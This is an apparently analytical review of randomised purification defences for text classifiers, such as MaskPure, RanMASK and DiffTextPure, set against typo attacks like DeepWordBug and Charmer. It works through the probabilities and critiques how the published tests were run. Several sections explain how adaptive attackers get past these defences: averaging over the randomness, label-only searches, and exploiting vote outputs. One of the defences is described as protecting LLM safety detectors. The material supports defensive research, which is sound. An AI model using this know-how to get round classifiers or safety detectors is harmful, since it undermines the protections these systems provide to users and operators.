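1. Calculate *k*, the number of words to leave visible, as 0.7 × *j* rounded to the nearest whole number.
2. Make 11 copies of the text. In each copy, choose *k* positions at random and put a mask in every other position.
3. Use the masked language model to fill every mask.
4. Use the classifier to compute the class probabilities for each refilled copy.
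5. Combine the 11 results with a voting rule, and output the class with the highest combined score.

A 40-word news item therefore has 28 visible words and 12 masks in each copy. The definitions and the stated masking rate of 30% show that *k* is the number of visible words, although the published wording of step 2 calls it the proportion to mask. The defender applies the method to every input because it is hard to tell which texts an attacker has altered. Each text takes 11 rounds of refilling and 11 classifications instead of a single classification.

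Suppose the attacked text is "The soup was cold and awfxl". It has six words, so *k* is 4 and each copy has two masks. Here are three possible copies, with invented refills in bold.

| Words hidden | Text after refilling |
|---|---|
| soup, awfxl | The **food** was cold and **bland** |
| The, cold | **My** soup was **thin** and awfxl |
| was, and | The soup **was** cold **and** awfxl |

The first copy no longer contains the typo. The refiller could not see the hidden word, so it guessed one that fits the context rather than correcting the spelling. If "cold" had also been hidden, it might have guessed "delicious". The second copy still contains the typo, but with different words around it. The third is identical to the attacked text because the hidden words, "was" and "and", were easy to guess.

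Gietz and Kalita use a separate, tuned refiller because purification should bring a text closer to the classifier's training data, and because training one network to both refill and classify may make each job harder. Their results are inconclusive. When both methods averaged the scores, MaskPure did better than the joint model against TextFooler on AG News but worse on IMDB. The joint model also had adversarial training, so the refiller was not the only difference.

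### Three voting rules

Gietz and Kalita illustrate their voting rules with five copies and two classes. The first five rows below show the classifier's scores for the copies, and the last three show the combined output under each rule.

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Copy 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Copy 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Copy 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
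| **Average of the scores** | 0.726 | 0.274 |
| **Share of the votes** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **All weight on the winner** | 1 | 0 |

The first rule averages each class's scores across the copies. For the first class, this gives (0.90 + 0.76 + 1.00 + 0.81 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.726. The second rule gives each copy one vote for its top class. The first class gets four votes out of five, so its score is 0.8. The third rule counts the same votes but gives the winning class a score of 1 and every other class 0.

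Averaging can choose a different class from voting. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a score of 0.55 on three copies and 0.10 on the other two. "Negative" wins the vote by three to two, but its average score is only 0.37, so averaging outputs "positive".

The second and third rules choose the same class from the same copies unless there is a tie. They differ only in the scores they return, which affects how much a score-based attacker can learn from each query.

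### How often does masking remove a typo?

MaskPure sometimes hides the typo and puts a sensible word in its place, but this happens too rarely to fully explain how it works. The following calculation, which does not come from any of the papers, shows this.

With one corrupted word and 30% masking, each copy loses the typo with probability 0.3. On average, 3.3 of the 11 copies no longer contain it. For a majority, at least six copies must lose it. The probability of this is the sum, for *i* from 6 to 11, of

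C(11, *i*) × 0.3<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.7<sup>11−*i*</sup>,

where C(11, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* copies out of 11. The sum is about 0.08. So about 92% of the time, most of the copies that vote still contain the typo. If every such copy were misclassified, the vote would nearly always go the attacker's way. Removal alone therefore cannot explain robustness to a single harmful typo.

Using more copies would not help, because the share of copies without the typo would settle closer to 30%, making a majority even less likely. In Sample Shielding, however, each sample omits 70% of the words, so with 100 samples and one typo, most samples will almost certainly not contain the typo.

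The calculation also assumes that each mask hides a whole word. If a program masked the tokenizer's pieces separately, all three pieces of "awfxl" would be masked in only 0.3³ = 2.7% of copies.

When a text contains several typos, the chance that a masked copy is classified correctly depends on how many of them the masking must remove. The probability of removing them all falls quickly as the number of typos grows. But a greedy attack can leave a text that only just fools the classifier, so removing any one typo may be enough to restore the correct label. The table gives the probabilities for both cases, assuming each word is masked independently.

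| Typos in the text | Copy loses all of them | Most of 11 copies lose all | Copy loses at least one | Most of 11 copies lose at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.0002 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.03 | below 0.000001 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The last column shows the best case for removal. It applies mainly to texts that an attacker made against an undefended classifier and then replayed. An attacker who searches against the full defence sees the combined output and can keep adding typos until that output changes. The final text may then contain more typos than are needed for a single copy to be misclassified, so removing one may not correct the prediction.

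### Changed context and a disturbed search

If most copies still contain the typo, something else must make the classifier label them correctly. The refilled words may do this by changing the context. A classifier judges "awfxl" together with the words around it, and the attacker chose that typo because it worked next to particular words. Si and colleagues found that just retraining a classifier with a new random seed made most stored adversarial texts fail. Changing some of the surrounding words may have a similar effect.

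An example from Li, Song and Qiu fits this explanation. TextFooler had changed many words in a film review, including "oil" to "oils" and "forever" to "endless". The researchers print four of the refilled copies, which all still contain "oils", and only one has "forever" again. Yet the classifier rated each copy 76% to 81% likely to be positive, the correct label. This is only one review, however, and it involves word substitutions and a classifier with adversarial training.

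The randomness may also disrupt the attacker's search. Each query produces new masks, so the same text can receive different scores. In the five-copy example, the scores for the first class have a standard deviation of about 0.33. If 11 copies varied that much, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.10 from one query to the next. In the invented DeepWordBug run on the soup review, the scores for the two best typos of "awful" differed by only 0.03. With this much noise, the attacker would often keep the less effective typo.

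The designers of Sample Shielding believe that this unreliable feedback explains part of their success. Li, Song and Qiu found that using more than ten copies brought no further improvement. They suspect that more copies smooth the scores, making small differences easier for the attacker to detect. In the example above, averaging 100 copies would reduce the noise from 0.10 to about 0.03.

The defence is weaker with too few copies. In a test of word-substitution attacks on 100 film reviews, a version that averaged ten copies got 72% right under attack, while a version with a single copy got 20% right and undefended BERT got 10%. A copy loses any given word equally often in both versions, so the difference must come from combining the copies. One likely reason is that a single copy sometimes gets a bad refill, which changes the label by accident. An attacker who makes hundreds of queries has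 hundreds of chances for this to happen, and the attack stops as soon as it does.

The two explanations have different implications for security. If the defence works mainly by changing the context, it should also stop a harmful text that an attacker found elsewhere. If it works mainly by disturbing the attacker's search, such texts still exist and the attacker has only failed to find them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, warn that randomness can obstruct an attacker's search without making a system robust.

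### Related methods: DiffuseDef and DiffTextPure

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, DiffuseDef applies randomised purification inside the network. A classifier such as BERT first turns the text into hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent it. A final layer then uses these to choose the class. Between these two stages, DiffuseDef adds random noise to the hidden states and uses a denoising model to remove it over several steps. It combines the results of several such runs before classification.

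Adding noise to hidden states is closer to image purification than masking is, because hidden states are continuous. The noise can also reach the part of the representation affected by the typo, while masking leaves any unmasked typo unchanged. But the tokenizer has already split the misspelled word into fragments before the noise is added, so the denoiser has to undo the typo's effect on the hidden states rather than correct the spelling.

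DiffTextPure, from Chen, Wei and colleagues, corrupts and then restores text before a language model reads it. It can be used to protect safety detectors, language models that judge whether a user's request is harmful. The method corrupts a text in one of two ways, either by replacing tokens with a mask or by replacing them with random other tokens from the vocabulary. Each token is replaced independently with a fixed probability, so the number of corrupted tokens varies from copy to copy, whereas MaskPure always hides the same number of words.

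Randomised purification includes a restoration step because language models can perform poorly on corrupted text. Smaller models have often not been trained on such text. Models from some commercial services that give users little control over the prompt may also follow instructions less well when the text is heavily corrupted.

The type of corruption could affect whether purification removes typos. Masks mark the positions that the restoring model has to fill, so it can leave the visible tokens unchanged, including any typos. If the corruption instead replaces tokens with random ones, the model has to detect which tokens are wrong. It might then correct a typo that the corruption missed, but it might also change an unusual but correct word, such as a name.

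*Adversarial Text Purification* proposes instructing a large language model to purify the text. The model can rewrite any part of the text, including typos that random masking would have missed. This is close to using a language model as a spelling corrector, and well-chosen typos pose the same risk.

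## What do the tests of randomised purification against character edits show?

The direct evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Gietz and Kalita ran one attack, DeepWordBug, against MaskPure on two datasets. They knew of no earlier test of randomised purification on typos. MaskPure performed well, but tests of closely related defences suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

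### MaskPure under DeepWordBug

Gietz and Kalita ran a fresh attack on each version of MaskPure, using 1,000 AG News texts and 100 IMDB reviews. They do not report 95% intervals, so the ones in brackets were worked out from the sample sizes.

| Voting rule | AG News: clean | AG News: under attack | IMDB: clean | IMDB: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.9% | 37.1% | 92.7% | 33.4% |
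| Average of the scores | 96.3% | 68.9% (66–72) | 92% | 63% (53–72) |
| Share of the votes | 95.9% | 79.2% (77–82) | 91% | 71% (61–79) |
| All weight on the winner | 95.7% | **87.8%** (86–90) | 92% | **78%** (69–85) |

The best rule cut DeepWordBug's success rate on AG News from 61% to 8%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, whereas the shared word codes of Jones and colleagues lowered it by about ten points on average. Even the weakest rule nearly doubled accuracy under attack on both datasets, so chance cannot explain the improvement.

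The IMDB figures are much less precise. The intervals for 71% and 78% overlap widely, and a difference of seven reviews in 100 could easily be due to chance. The undefended figures must come from a different sample, since 33.4% of 100 reviews is not a whole number.

Gietz and Kalita compared the three rules on the same texts they used for their main results. Choosing the best rule from those results tends to overstate how well it will do on new texts. On AG News this bias is probably small, because the gap between the top two rules is large for a sample of 1,000. The rules also ranked in the same order in all five comparisons that included all three, two with typos and three with word substitutions. The other settings are harder to judge, because Gietz and Kalita omit, for lack of space, how they chose a masking rate of 30%. If they tuned it on the test texts, every MaskPure figure is somewhat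 too high.

The last two rules differ only in the scores they return, so the 8.6-point gap between them on AG News comes from the scores the attacker sees, not from better purification.

DeepWordBug is also a fairly weak attack. It left an undefended BERT with 37.1% accuracy on AG News, while Charmer, at its 98.5% success rate, would leave a similar classifier with about 1%. DeepWordBug's typos also suit MaskPure, because each one stays inside a single word and leaves every other word in its place. Gietz and Kalita did not test inserted spaces, look-alike letters or invisible characters, and they did not run Charmer or TextBugger.

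### Does the refilling help?

MaskPure differs from older randomised defences mainly in the refilling step. Gietz and Kalita list two defences without this step, RanMASK and SAFER. SAFER, a 2020 method, replaces random words with synonyms instead of masking them. The table shows accuracy under attack on AG News. In the TextFooler test, the attacker could choose from 50 candidate replacements per word.

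| Defence | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 77.1% | 68.6% |
| SAFER | 78.4% | – |
| MaskPure, share of the votes | 79.2% | 69.3% |
| MaskPure, all weight on the winner | **87.8%** | **84.0%** |

When MaskPure returns vote shares, it is 2.1 points ahead of RanMASK on typos and 0.7 points ahead on word substitutions, both within the margin of error. It has its large lead only when it hides the vote count from the attacker, which a defender could also do with RanMASK or SAFER.

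Gietz and Kalita call the comparison with SAFER unfair to MaskPure because SAFER's synonym table assumes knowledge of the attacker's vocabulary. This objection is reasonable for TextFooler, but the table contains no typos, so it gives SAFER no such advantage against DeepWordBug. Three quite different ways of changing random words led to nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the random changes and the vote provide most of the robustness and that refilling adds little. Refilling may still be worth having because it lets the defender keep an ordinary classifier instead of training one on masked text.

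This reading depends on figures of uncertain origin. Gietz and Kalita did not run RanMASK or SAFER themselves, and they credit the figures for other defences to Li, Song and Qiu. But the tables of Li, Song and Qiu contain no results for DeepWordBug or SAFER, and none for RanMASK on AG News. Gietz and Kalita's own overview also lists SAFER as a word-level defence only, which is inconsistent with reporting a score for it against DeepWordBug, a character-level attack. The RanMASK figures more likely come from its designers, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, who claim it protects against typos as well as synonyms. A cleaner test would run one classifier with and without refilling, under the same attack and voting rule.

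### Two very different figures for RanMASK

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, reran RanMASK under DeepWordBug and got 47.7% accuracy on AG News instead of 77.1%. They were comparing it with their own defence, which deletes random words without marking the gaps. They trained RoBERTa on texts with 90% of the words masked or deleted, then combined its predictions on 100 such copies of each input. The attacker could see the combined system's confidence. The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

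| Dataset (average length in words) | No defence | Random masking | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics (38) | 43.5% | 47.7% | **56.9%** |
| IMDB, film reviews (231) | 30.0% | 45.9% | **49.9%** |
| SpamAssassin, spam (228) | 80.2% | 92.1% | **94.3%** |
| LUN, unreliable news (270) | 78.5% | 90.5% | **93.3%** |
| SatNews, satirical news (385) | 61.4% | 80.8% | **81.8%** |

On AG News, masking raised accuracy under attack by only four points and lowered clean accuracy by nearly three. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under attack by 16 points and lowered clean accuracy by eight. The results for spam are more encouraging, as both defences kept accuracy under attack above 92% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point, although undefended RoBERTa already did well there. Spam is also a more realistic target than news topics, since few people gain anything from having a sports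 report misclassified as business.

A difference in masking rate is one likely reason the two RanMASK figures for AG News differ by almost 30 points. Gietz and Kalita do not state the rate behind the 77.1%, but they give the clean accuracy in that test as 95.3%. Elsewhere they quote RanMASK's accuracy on AG News as 96.2% with 40% of the words masked, 94.5% with 70% and 91.1% with 90%, which suggests that the rate in that test was well below 90%. Huang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 91.7% in their rerun, which fits their stated rate.

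Masking 90% of the words sounds as though it should remove nearly every typo, and it does if there is only one. But DeepWordBug made about 12 edits on average when it fooled an undefended BERT on AG News. Suppose those edits misspell 12 of 40 words. With 90% masking, each copy shows just four words, and the chance that all four are free of typos is

C(28, 4) / C(40, 4) = 20,475 / 91,390 ≈ 22%.

Most copies would then contain at least one misspelt word and few other words. The attacker also misspells the most informative words first, so the remaining clean words are often the least useful. This shows how heavy masking can fail on short texts, but it does not prove that a lower masking rate is better.

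The voting rule could explain another part of the gap. In Gietz and Kalita's tests, changing the rule moved MaskPure's accuracy on AG News by up to 19 points, and they do not say which scores RanMASK returned to the attacker in the test that gave 77.1%. The 77.1% may also come from a variant that Zeng and colleagues propose, in which a language model's probability for each word determines how often the defence masks it. They introduced this variant to improve robustness under attack. If it masks improbable words more often, it would hide typos much more often than uniform masking does.

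The choice of base model probably matters less, because RoBERTa was no weaker than BERT without a defence. It kept 43.5% accuracy in the rerun, compared with 37.1% for BERT in Gietz and Kalita's test. The attacks may also have differed, because Huang and colleagues used a modified version of TextAttack. Their ten-minute limit on each attack cannot explain the low figure, because they counted unfinished attacks as failures, which can only raise a defence's measured accuracy.

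The gain from random masking against DeepWordBug on AG News can be four points or about forty, depending on details that summary tables usually omit. These results don't establish which figure is more typical of RanMASK. MaskPure's 87.8% comes from one set-up, chosen by its designers, and deserves the same caution until an independent group reruns the test.

Huang and colleagues also replayed typos that had already fooled the undefended RoBERTa. RanMASK classified 82.8% of those AG News texts correctly, and random deletion 81.5%. These figures look far better than 47.7% and 56.9%, but the attacker never searched for typos that fool the defended systems. Much of this apparent protection may come from using a different trained model, as with the retrained BERT of Si and colleagues.

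### Can results on word substitutions stand in for typos?

Most other tests of purification used word substitutions. Robustness to word substitutions was a poor predictor of robustness to typos for adversarial training, but it may be a better one for randomised defences, because a mask hides a word completely whether the attacker misspelt it or replaced it with a synonym.

The available comparisons fit this idea. On AG News, MaskPure with its best rule kept 87.8% accuracy under DeepWordBug and 84.0% under TextFooler. In tests by Huang and colleagues, random masking kept 47.7% and 48.5% under the same attacks, and random deletion kept 56.9% and 56.1%. Word-substitution results are therefore useful indirect evidence about ordinary typos, but weaker evidence about edits that split or join words.

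Li, Song and Qiu tested their method on 1,000 texts per dataset. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack. BERT-Attack uses a masked language model to suggest replacement words, and the number of candidates is how many replacements the attacker may try for each word.

| Attack and candidates per word | IMDB: no defence | IMDB: purified | AG News: no defence | AG News: purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
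| TextFooler, 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack, 12 | 18.5% | 76.7% | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| TextFooler, 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| BERT-Attack, 48 | 3.2% | 44.5% | 14.1% | 22.5% |

Purification helped in every row, but it helped less when the attacker had more options. On AG News with 48 candidates, it added only eight points. This matters for typos because an attacker such as Charmer tries 83 changes at each promising position, far more than DeepWordBug's four per word. Li, Song and Qiu suspect that long candidate lists damage the meaning of the text, in which case some of the attacker's successes should not count. Allowing more character edits could also damage the meaning.

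Part of the protection also came from how Li, Song and Qiu trained the classifier. In their 100-review test, purification in front of an ordinary BERT kept 72% accuracy against TextFooler with 12 candidates. Training one network to classify and refill raised this to 76%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 86%. MaskPure uses no adversarial training, so its results are a better guide to what purification can do alone. With score averaging, MaskPure kept 73% accuracy on IMDB and 63.9% on AG News against this attack. Its best rule reached 82% on IMDB, half a point above Li, Song and Qiu's main result, but that difference is too small to be meaningful on 100 reviews.

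In Li, Song and Qiu's tables, the five baseline figures for undefended RoBERTa, including a clean accuracy of 97.3%, are identical for IMDB and AG News. This looks like a copying mistake, so readers cannot tell from these figures how much purification helped RoBERTa on AG News.

Li, Song and Qiu also ran a genetic attack, which recombines promising sets of substitutions. Purification raised accuracy on IMDB under this attack from 45% to 79%. The survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed wrongly credits Li, Song and Qiu with a DeepWordBug test and with results on Yelp and SST-2, two datasets they did not use. Gietz and Kalita, who cite the later conference version of the same work, confirm that it did not include DeepWordBug. A reader relying on the survey would therefore count two tests of purification on typos in these two papers, which contain only one.

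### A language model that sees the answer

*Adversarial Text Purification* reports the highest accuracy of any of these methods against TextFooler on IMDB with 50 candidates, but the test gave the defence the correct label, which no real defender has. The researchers used GPT-3.5, a commercial language model, to rewrite attacked texts. Their main prompt casts the model as a teacher marking a quiz. It supplies the altered sentence, the classifier's wrong label and the correct label, and asks for a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier will assign to the correct class.

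A defender who knew the correct label would not need a classifier. The researchers tried two other prompts on AG News, again with 50 candidates per word:

| Prompt | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Full prompt with the correct label | 81.3% |
| Without the instruction to correct the label | 78% |
| Plain request for a paraphrase | 52.7% |

The researchers take the 78% figure as evidence that the method works when the correct label is unknown. However, they say only that they removed an instruction from that prompt, and don't say whether the model could still see the label. The 52.7% figure is the safest estimate of what rewriting can do for a real defender. It is well above the 19.4% that Li, Song and Qiu reported for undefended BERT, though the two studies used different BERT classifiers.

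Even 52.7% is probably too high, because the attacker never searched against the complete system. The researchers collected texts that had fooled the undefended classifier and then rewrote them. The figures for earlier purification, which they present as a baseline, come from fresh attacks. Their comparison of 81.3% with 34.9% is therefore skewed by both an easier test and a prompt that contains the answer.

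Rewriting can also change a text's meaning. In one example, the original news item reports that consumer prices fell after a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. In GPT-3.5's version, prices fell because of "a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier correctly labels both as business news, so the mistake does not lower measured accuracy. In another example, the model smoothed the sentence but kept "deception battalion massa", which TextFooler had substituted for "fraud squad chief".

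### How much computing does it take?

If the refiller fills all the masks in a copy at once, MaskPure's 11 copies take 22 passes through a BERT-sized network instead of one. Gietz and Kalita give no running times. As a rough guide, Huang and colleagues estimate from their tests that a prediction from 100 masked copies takes about 0.1 seconds for a news item and 0.3 seconds for a film review on an A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. MaskPure's 22 passes should take less. That is fast enough for many uses, but the extra computation would matter for a service that filters millions of messages.

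Random deletion is faster than masking because the classifier reads much shorter texts. Deleting 90% of the words cuts a 231-word review to about 23 words, while masking them leaves its length unchanged. On film reviews, deletion was about four times as fast.

The defences also differ in how much training they need. Huang and colleagues needed about 14 hours to train RoBERTa on masked AG News texts, 6 hours on texts with deletions and 9 hours on ordinary texts. With MaskPure, only the refiller needs extra training.

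The extra computation also slows attacks down, for testers as much as for attackers. DeepWordBug took an average of 7 seconds per film review against undefended RoBERTa, 62 seconds against random deletion and 155 seconds against random masking. It may send up to five queries per word, or about 1,000 for a typical review, and each query against MaskPure requires 22 passes.

A test with Charmer would take more computation but is still practical. For a 240-character news item, one round of the full attack takes about 2,100 queries, or about 47,000 passes through MaskPure's networks. This would take less than a minute on one A100 at the speeds Huang and colleagues measured. Charmer stops after at most 20 rounds on AG News, so attacking 100 items would take little more than a day. By comparison, Huang and colleagues used about 200 days of processor time for their attacks.

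## Would the results hold against an attacker who knows about the randomness?

Gao and colleagues designed DeepWordBug for classifiers that return the same probabilities whenever they receive the same text. MaskPure returns different probabilities each time, and its best voting rule returns only a 1 for the winning class and a 0 for the rest. Either property can make the attack fail on a text where a better search would succeed. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that such defences trick the usual greedy searches, and they call for attacks that can cope with majority voting.

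### How noise misleads a greedy search

Suppose an attacker is choosing between two typos of "awful". Averaged over all possible masks, the defended classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.60 with "awfxl" and 0.63 with "awul", so "awfxl" is the better choice. But the attacker sees only one random result for each, say 0.68 for "awfxl" and 0.57 for "awul", and so keeps "awul".

If single results vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.10 (about what 11 copies might produce) and follow a normal distribution, this happens often. Repeating each query and averaging the results makes it rarer:

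| Queries averaged per typo | Remaining noise | Chance of keeping the worse typo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.045 | 32% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% |

An attacker who makes one query per typo chooses little better than at random. The same noise affects the ranking of the words. The attacker therefore makes poorer choices and may run out of edits, although the classifier is no better at classifying text with typos such as "awfxl".

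Noise can also produce false successes. If the defended system labels each of 200 trial texts correctly 99% of the time, there is an 87% chance that it mislabels at least one, even though it would almost always label that text correctly on a second try. Testers should therefore resubmit the final text several times before counting it as a success.

### How a vote hides the scores

Here is what DeepWordBug's ranking step would show the attacker under each of MaskPure's three voting rules, with invented numbers for 11 copies:

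| Word replaced | Average of the scores | Share of the votes | All weight on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 |
| soup | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |
| cold | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1 |
| awful | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1 |

Under the first two rules, "awful" is clearly the word to misspell. Under the third, the ranking is arbitrary.

The next step of the attack suffers even more, because TextAttack's greedy search keeps a typo only if it lowers the correct class's score. A typo that moves the vote from 11–0 to 7–4 brings the attacker much closer to success, but the search discards it because the score is still 1. The attack therefore never combines the damage from several words, and succeeds only if typos in a single word change the winner. If Gietz and Kalita used this search unchanged, their best result mainly measures resistance to one misspelt word.

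Hiding the votes doesn't remove any adversarial texts, because a text that beats the second rule should also beat the third. An attacker who can run their own copy of the defence can count the votes there. Against that attacker, the 79.2% that MaskPure kept on AG News with visible vote shares is more realistic than 87.8%, and a better search could lower it further.

### Averaging over the randomness

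The standard remedy for noise is expectation over transformation, which means attacking the average output instead of a single random one. It became standard through *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which credits the method to a 2017 paper with the same first author. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a small change that maximises

E<sub>*t*</sub>[*L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)],

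where *t* is the defence's random change to the image, *L* is the loss and E<sub>*t*</sub> is the average over all such changes. The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few random samples at each step.

Two of the nine image defences in the 2018 study relied on randomness. One switched off random parts of the network, and the other resized and padded the image at random. The averaged attack reduced accuracy to 0% for both. In all, seven of the nine defences made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial images. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

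Attackers on text usually average scores rather than gradients, as in the table of typos above. Averaging also recovers some of what the third voting rule hides, because the winner varies between queries when the vote is close. If each copy independently votes for the correct class with probability 0.9, a majority of 11 copies is wrong about 0.3 times in 1,000 queries. This rises to 12 times at a probability of 0.8, 78 at 0.7 and 247 at 0.6. An attacker can therefore measure progress once a text is fairly close to being misclassified. When the text is further away, nearly every answer is a 1, so averaging reveals nothing.

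### Attacks that need only the label

Hard-label attacks never use scores, so hiding the scores doesn't hinder them. SSPAttack, one of several that Chen and colleagues compare in *OASIS*, first replaces enough words to make the classifier err, then restores the original words where it can without losing the error.

The same idea would work with typos. An attacker could start with "Teh suop wsa codl adn awfxl", which the classifier gets wrong, and correct one word at a time. If the label is still wrong after "Teh" is corrected, the attacker keeps the correction. If correcting "awfxl" brings back the right label, the attacker restores the typo. The attacker only needs to know whether the label is still wrong, so an output of 1 and 0 is enough. Against a randomised defence, the attacker would repeat each query and use the majority result.

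Label-only attacks succeed fairly often on undefended classifiers, so a system cannot rely on withholding its scores. Chen and colleagues limited the attacker to 1,000 queries and 10% of the words. Their sequence of three attacks fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 44.8% of SST-2 texts and 36.8% of AG News texts. The best single label-only attack on that model, HQAAttack, reached 43.8% and 32.5%. All of these attacks replaced words, and the study did not test them on a randomised or voting defence.

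### What averaging has done to text defences

The main test of averaging on text is in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022). The defence uses a detector to flag unnatural texts, then replaces a random 25% of the words in flagged texts with synonyms before BERT classifies them. It classifies one random version of each text, without voting across several versions.

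The modified TextFooler and BERT-Attack used the average score of five random versions at each step. The table shows accuracy under attack. MR is another set of film-review sentences, and MNLI consists of sentence pairs.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TextFooler, averaged | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 72.3% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 59.3% |
| MR | 66.2% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 53.1% |
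| MNLI | 68.1% | 63.4% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| IMDB | 89.2% | 87.3% | 85.4% | 82.6% |

Averaging lowered accuracy in every case, but only by 2 to 7 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that averaging works less well on text than on images. They argue that an image attacker needs the average to find the right direction, while a text attacker uses it only to discard unstable candidates. They add that a text has only a finite number of acceptable synonyms, so there may be few stable adversarial texts.

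The first argument leaves out that a greedy text attack also uses scores to choose its direction, both when it ranks words and when it picks a replacement. The second argument is reasonable for synonyms but weaker for typos, since even the six-word soup sentence has 4,483 versions that are one character edit away.

The averaged attack was also weak. Averaging five samples removes only about half of the noise. In Wang and colleagues' description, the attacker makes five random versions of the text and submits those, instead of submitting the same text five times. If the defence then randomised these versions again, the attacker was averaging over heavier changes than the defence normally makes.

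Their other results give a stronger reason for doubt. In separate tests on SST-2 without the detector, they tested the defended system against texts stored from an attack on undefended BERT and against a fresh attack on the defended system itself. They did this for random synonyms and for back-translation, which translates the text into another language and back. The table again shows accuracy under attack.

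| Attack | No defence | Synonyms, stored texts | Synonyms, fresh attack | Back-translation, stored texts | Back-translation, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 36.2% | 59.6% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 36.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 35.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 19.8% | 68.5% | 63.6% | 72.1% | 58.0% |

Against random synonyms, both word-substitution attacks did less damage when run afresh than their stored texts did, although a fresh attack should do more. An attacker using BERT-Attack would have done far better by attacking an ordinary BERT and submitting the resulting texts to the defended system. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists a similar pattern, in which attacks without access to the model beat attacks with full access, as a sign that the attack is failing for reasons other than the model's robustness.

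The stored texts also did more damage than the averaged attacks, which left accuracy at 65.8% and 59.3% on SST-2. The comparison is inexact because the averaged attacks were also run against the detector. Still, an attack that does worse than replaying old texts can't show that a defence withstands an informed attacker.

Back-translation, by contrast, looked like the best defence on stored texts but gave no protection against fresh word-substitution attacks. Wang and colleagues explain that the translation network can itself be attacked. Another likely reason is that the network returns the same translation each time, so there is no noise to disrupt the attacker's search.

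The DeepWordBug results are harder to interpret because a spelling checker ran before every random change. Wang and colleagues also ran DeepWordBug against a version in which a masked language model replaced a random part of the sentence, and accuracy under a fresh attack was 61.3%. This is close to a test of purification on typos, but it used a single copy, and the spelling checker may account for much of the result. They tested averaged attacks only with word substitutions against random synonyms, not with character edits or against refilled text.

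*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) comes closer to testing an averaged character-level attack. Its defence adds random noise to the numbers inside the network, and was tested against attacks including TextBugger, which uses both typos and word substitutions. With the normal limit on queries, the averaging versions of TextBugger and TextFooler did worse than the originals because they ran out of queries before finding an adversarial text. With ten times as many queries, averaging did reduce the classifier's accuracy under attack. The researchers take these results as evidence that averaging is impractical. That is true for an online service that limits queries, but an attacker who has downloaded the classifier faces no such limit.

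### How time limits favour slow defences

The rule for when to stop an attack can decide the result of a test. Huang and colleagues set a ten-minute limit and counted unfinished attacks as failures, which makes a defence look better simply for being slow.

The clearest case is Clare, an attack that replaces and inserts words suggested by a masked language model. On SatNews, the dataset with the longest texts, every Clare attack on the two randomised defences ran out of time. Accuracy under attack was therefore the same as clean accuracy, 91.2% with random masking and 93.2% with random deletion, and these figures do not measure robustness to Clare.

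On AG News, random masking kept 77.3% accuracy under Clare and random deletion only 67.9%, although deletion had done better against DeepWordBug. Huang and colleagues attribute deletion's lower accuracy under Clare to its speed, which allowed a stronger attack. Deletion is about three times as fast as masking, and the attacker made an average of 8,891 queries against it, compared with 4,253 against masking.

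Such a limit would affect an averaged attack even more. DeepWordBug makes about 1,000 queries to attack a film review. Repeating each query 100 times against MaskPure would take 2.2 million network passes, or nearly two hours on an A100 at the speeds Huang and colleagues measured. Under a ten-minute limit, the attack would count as a failure.

A limit on queries is fairer than a limit on time, because a time limit can make a defence look stronger just because its code is slow. But an attacker who averages the results of 25 queries for each typo can try only one twenty-fifth as many typos under the same query limit. Reporting accuracy at several limits, up to the point where more queries stop helping, would show whether a defence makes attacks impossible or only increases the number of queries they need.

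### What stronger attacks did to image purification

Image purification has had more of this scrutiny. DiffPure, the best-known method, removes the added noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. When its designers attacked the complete system, it kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced a stronger attack that cut accuracy to 46.88% under the same limit on pixel changes.

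Computing gradients through dozens of noise-removal steps was difficult because it takes a lot of memory, so *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed a more reliable test procedure. *ADBM* (2024) still found the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and argued that a reliable test is worth the heavy computation it requires.

Some studies still don't run such tests. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, compare image purifiers only under non-adaptive attacks, which they call the practical setting. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that DiffPure substantially restores accuracy, but the paper's attack on the classifier did not take gradients through the purifier.

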